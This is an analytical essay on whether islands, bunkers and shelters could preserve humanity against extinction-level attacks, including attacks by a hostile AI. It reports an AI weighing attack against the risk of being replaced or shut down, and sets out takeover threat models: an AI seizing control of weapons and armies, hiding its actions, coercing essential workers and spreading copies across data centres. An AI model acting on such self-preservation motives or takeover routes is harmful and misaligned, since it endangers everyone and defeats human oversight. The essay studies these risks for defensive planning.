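In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the step from 99% to 100% is much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because extinction also prevents every future generation from existing. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the participants agreed with Parfit, though about half did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

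For someone who agrees with Parfit, sheltering a few thousand people would achieve a lot for very little money. Materials for Ulrik Horn's inflatable tents would cost about $39 million for 5,000 people, compared with $63 trillion for the whole world. Even at Biosphere 2's price of $19 million per resident, room for 5,000 would cost $95 billion. But someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today would gain almost nothing from either shelter, because so few of them would fit inside.

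### Could an attack kill everyone?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes studying this question with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate, leaving aside whether it would try.

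RAND concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction. Vermeer says that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and wouldn't irradiate all usable farmland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing a nuclear attack. RAND warned that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

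The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health is more pessimistic. It considers nuclear war and the misuse of AI unlikely but thinks both have "extinction potential", according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. It points out that famine after a nuclear war would affect countries far from the fighting. That is a good reason to expect an enormous number of deaths, but such a famine could kill billions and still leave millions alive.

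Vermeer takes pathogens more seriously. If a disease killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people, the number left would be

$$8.2 \times 10^9 \times 0.0001 = 820{,}000$$

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill about 99.99994% of the world's population to leave only 5,000 people alive.

If the 820,000 survivors were spread evenly, a town of 50,000 would have five, and they might never find the survivors in the next town. Five thousand people already living together in a well-stocked refuge could have better prospects than all those scattered survivors.

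RAND's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes a more cautious claim about pathogens than Vermeer's article in Scientific American. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team writes that it was "not able to determine" whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk, but can't rule it out. Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He says somebody probably could design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could spread them rapidly around the world. The two statements are compatible, since a pathogen can kill nearly everyone it infects without reaching everyone.

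In both versions, the attacker's main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would have to find and kill them after the people who maintained its power stations and data centres had died. The team expects that the infrastructure AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down" by then.

Heating the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. These gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, far longer than any shelter's supplies would last. But the attacker would have to hide chemical production on a huge scale, and the team couldn't say what AI would contribute.

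A capable attacker might also combine methods. The team suggests that a pathogen wouldn't need to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker then fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A pathogen that killed 99% would leave 82 million survivors. For 12,000 warheads to reach them all, each would have to hit a separate group of about 6,800 people. Survivors might well gather in towns of that size, but families in shelters scattered across the countryside would be much harder to target.

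Vermeer's team thinks an AI could cause extinction only if it had all of the following:

- the goal of killing everyone;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people.

Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, has all four capabilities. The study is therefore reassuring about current AI systems, which can't maintain their own power supply, but much less so about the most dangerous attacker shelters might have to withstand. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

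### An attacker with plenty of time

Critics of the study object that a superintelligent AI wouldn't have to limit itself to RAND's three methods or kill everyone at once. It could take control first, which requires far fewer deaths. They cite the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 Dutch inhabitants. Once in control, they argue, an AI could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

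A reader replied that this criticism changes the question, because RAND deliberately studied methods of killing everyone, and losing control of a country doesn't make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. This is a fair defence of the study. But the critics' point matters more to people deciding whether to build a refuge, because they need to know whether its occupants would survive for decades.

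Suppose 1,000 isolated groups survive an attack. If the attacker finds half of the remaining groups every year, only one will be left after ten years. If it finds 5% a year, about 600 will be left after ten years and six after a century. Refuges therefore work much better if the attacker loses interest or its power supply than if it keeps searching.

### How many people are enough?

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments where people live and left the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

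Estimates of the smallest population that could recover vary widely. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that about 100 people might be enough if they began again as hunter-gatherers. Research on long space voyages addresses a similar problem. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of more than 6,000 years and found that a starting crew of 98 could complete it, provided it followed strict rules about who had children together. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had earlier recommended at least 14,000 people for a much shorter voyage, because he wanted the population to be able to recover from a disaster on the way. Vermeer's few thousand is closer to the usual figure in conservation biology, where Lochran Traill and colleagues found in 2007 that the median estimate for 212 species was 4,169.

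One reason that small populations struggle is inbreeding. If N people have children at random, the share of their genetic diversity that remains after t generations is roughly

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right)^t$$

A group of 50 people would keep about 90% of its genetic diversity after ten generations, and a group of 500 would keep 99%. On these figures, inbreeding alone wouldn't wipe out a group of a few hundred. Accidents, disease and violence are more immediate dangers. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island with about 18 Polynesians. Ten years later, only one of the group's 15 men was alive, and most of the others had died by violence. The population still grew to 193 by 1856.

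Small groups also lack skills. A hundred people might include a doctor and a mechanic, but they couldn't make antibiotics or ball bearings, and they would lose a lot of knowledge whenever a specialist died. A refuge meant to preserve an industrial society needs far more people than one meant only to prevent extinction.

### Islands and other refuges

Islands have protected people from pandemics. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its borders, and influenza killed nobody there. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. During COVID, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, according to *No Place to Hide?*, a review of regional resilience. Islands generally scored worse on measures of health security, so good hospitals probably don't explain the difference.

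*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 international indices to score island countries from 0 to 1 on how well they could preserve a technological civilisation through a catastrophic pandemic. Australia scores highest (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). Public health researcher Nick Wilson, quoted in a University of Otago announcement of an earlier ranking, suggested that New Zealand could plan jointly with other likely survivors such as Australia.

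Closing a border is expensive, but *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* finds that it would be worth the cost under some plausible conditions. This depends mostly on the expected number of deaths, so a longer closure, or one that cuts off more trade, is justified only against a deadlier disease. The calculation also assumes that closure has some chance of keeping the disease out.

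That chance would be poor against a pathogen that spreads before anyone feels ill. Suppose 15,000 people fly into New Zealand each day, they are as likely to be infected as anyone else, and infections double every three days. If officials detected the pathogen when 0.1% of the world had caught it, about 65 infected people would already have landed. An island would need either much earlier detection or people already living apart from everyone else.

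In 2015, the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed keeping isolated underground refuges occupied at all times. New crews could quarantine before joining the people already inside. This would protect the occupants from an attack that came without warning, as long as the quarantine lasted longer than the pathogen could go undetected. A disease that caused no symptoms for a year would get past a six-month quarantine unless tests could detect it.

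Islands in the southern hemisphere might also survive a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) rates Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. New Zealand could probably feed itself even in a severe case, but without trade it might not be able to maintain its energy supply or make essential components. Boyd and Wilson warn that such failures could make society break down rapidly. According to the University of Otago, the researchers knew of no government plan for such a catastrophe and did not know whether anyone had considered who should get rationed supplies first.

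| Refuge | Helps most against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Southern island country | Pandemics detected early, nuclear winter | Needs imported parts and fuel, and everyone knows where it is |
| Missile submarine | The first weeks of a pandemic or nuclear war | Food runs out within months |
| Underground refuge with people always inside | Pathogens that spread unnoticed, fallout | Limited supplies, and heavy bombs if an attacker finds it |
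| Isolated people who live off the land | Pandemics, the collapse of trade | One visitor could bring in a disease |

Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2015 that purpose-built refuges would make a difference in few scenarios. Submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection, and many disasters would either leave plenty of survivors anyway or kill people inside refuges too. His argument is strongest for natural pandemics and ordinary nuclear wars. A deliberate pandemic that spread unnoticed might be an exception, because submarines and bunkers change crews often and could be infected before anyone raised the alarm. All of these refuges would be unlikely to survive an AI that had drones and years to search for them.

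### Would survivors discourage an attack?

Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with unacceptable losses afterwards, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim. Gerald Monroe's forum argument uses the threat of retaliation, which is punishment. Vitalik Buterin relies on denial, hoping that a high chance of partial failure would discourage a powerful AI.

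How well this works depends on what the AI stands to lose. Suppose that total success is worth 1 to it, its present position is worth S, and its position after a partly failed attack is worth f. With a chance p of total success, attacking is better than waiting if

$$p + (1-p)f > S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{S-f}{1-f}$$

The table shows how confident each of two AIs would have to be before attacking. The first is nearly satisfied with its position (S = 0.9). The second expects people to replace it or take away much of its power (S = 0.5).

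| After a partly failed attack | Satisfied AI | Threatened AI |
|---|---|---|
| People shut it down (f = 0) | 90% | 50% |
| It keeps half of what it wants (f = 0.5) | 80% | Any chance is enough |
| Survivors hide and it controls the rest (f = 0.85) | 33% | Any chance is enough |

Based on these made-up values, Buterin seems to be right about an AI that is doing well and could lose everything. Survivors who can only hide, such as a few thousand people on a remote island, could preserve the species but would give the AI little reason not to attack. To deter it, survivors would need enough power, organisation and equipment to shut it down.

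The two reasons for partial protection, survival and deterrence, also conflict over secrecy. A hidden refuge is more likely to survive, but it can't deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

Denial is less reliable against small groups that want to kill as many people as possible. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult switched to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Filters that made biological attacks fail could still save many lives, but a group like this might choose another weapon.

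### Does the AI still need workers?

An AI might also hold back from attacking because it needs people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, describes an optimistic argument that AI will become superintelligent before it can survive without human infrastructure, so an AI that caused civilisation to collapse would die out while some people survived. The argument agrees with RAND's view of today's systems, but it predicts only that the attack would eventually fail, not that the AI would realise this in time to hold back.

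Even then, the AI might not need everyone. The 27 million essential workers estimated earlier make up about 8% of the American population. An AI that wanted to keep the power stations running could try to spare those workers and kill the other 92%. This would be hard with a contagious pathogen, because workers would catch it from their families, but easier with drones or by withholding food. The AI could also threaten the workers' families to keep them at their jobs. Its need for labour is therefore a strong reason not to attack indiscriminately, but a weaker reason not to kill selectively or coerce people.

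### Who would retaliate?

Monroe likened shelters to a missile submarine, which deters an attack because its crew can destroy the attacker's cities. But civilians in a shelter can't retaliate, and American submarines could do so even if nobody at home had a shelter. Shelters add to the threat of retaliation mainly if they protect the soldiers, factory workers and officials a country would need to continue a war.

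Retaliation also requires a known attacker. Broad and Metz argue in *AI could possibly end humanity* that deterrence can work against intentional threats, and note that states long suspected of having anthrax have not used it to end human life. But the source of a biological attack can be hard to trace. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to publicly identify its main suspect, a scientist at a US Army laboratory who died before any trial.

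Retaliating against an AI acting alone would present other problems. Defenders could attack its data centres, chip factories and power stations, which are large and hard to hide, but many of these might be in the defenders' own country, where hospitals and banks use them too. If copies of the AI were running elsewhere, destroying one data centre might achieve little. And if the AI already controlled the army, as Consensus-1 in effect does, no organised force would be left to retaliate. Against an AI, Monroe's argument therefore depends on the defenders keeping control of their own weapons.

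### The Cold War dispute

During the Cold War, strategists disagreed about whether civil defence made nuclear war less or more likely. Herman Kahn, who had worked at RAND, defended it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He argued that if a war would kill nearly all of a country's people, its enemies wouldn't believe its threats to fight for an ally and could blackmail it in a crisis. Shelters would make such threats more believable and would save lives if deterrence failed, including in an accidental war that no threat could have prevented.

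Opponents answered that each superpower felt safe partly because it could destroy the other's cities in return. If one side could protect its people, the other might fear that it was preparing to strike first, and might build more weapons or even attack before those preparations were complete. Evacuating cities looked especially dangerous, because in a crisis it could resemble the last step before an attack.

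In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, warned that Soviet civil defence plans would weaken American deterrence. He cited Soviet manuals that said civil defence could limit deaths to 3% or 4% of the population. In a 1978 assessment, the CIA estimated that an American attack would cause more than 100 million Soviet casualties if there was little time to prepare, and that a week or more of preparation might reduce the number to the low tens of millions. But the agency didn't believe that this protection would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk nuclear war.

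The episode gives each side some support. The CIA's judgement suggests that imperfect shelters don't make leaders reckless, because tens of millions of casualties would still be a catastrophe. But the Soviet programme alarmed Americans such as Nitze, who used it to argue for stronger American forces. The Carter administration instead decided in 1978 to improve American civil defence, partly to keep the Soviet Union from coercing the United States in a crisis. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove either side right.

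Switzerland built shelters for nearly everyone without frightening its neighbours, because it had no nuclear weapons and no plans to attack anyone. The same shelters would look more threatening in a country that was also racing to build the most powerful AI and large numbers of drones. That country could cause less alarm by building them steadily in peacetime, as the Swiss did, than by rushing people underground in a crisis. Masks and air filters are easier to share with rivals than shelters are, and sharing them would give rivals less reason to suspect preparations for a biological attack.
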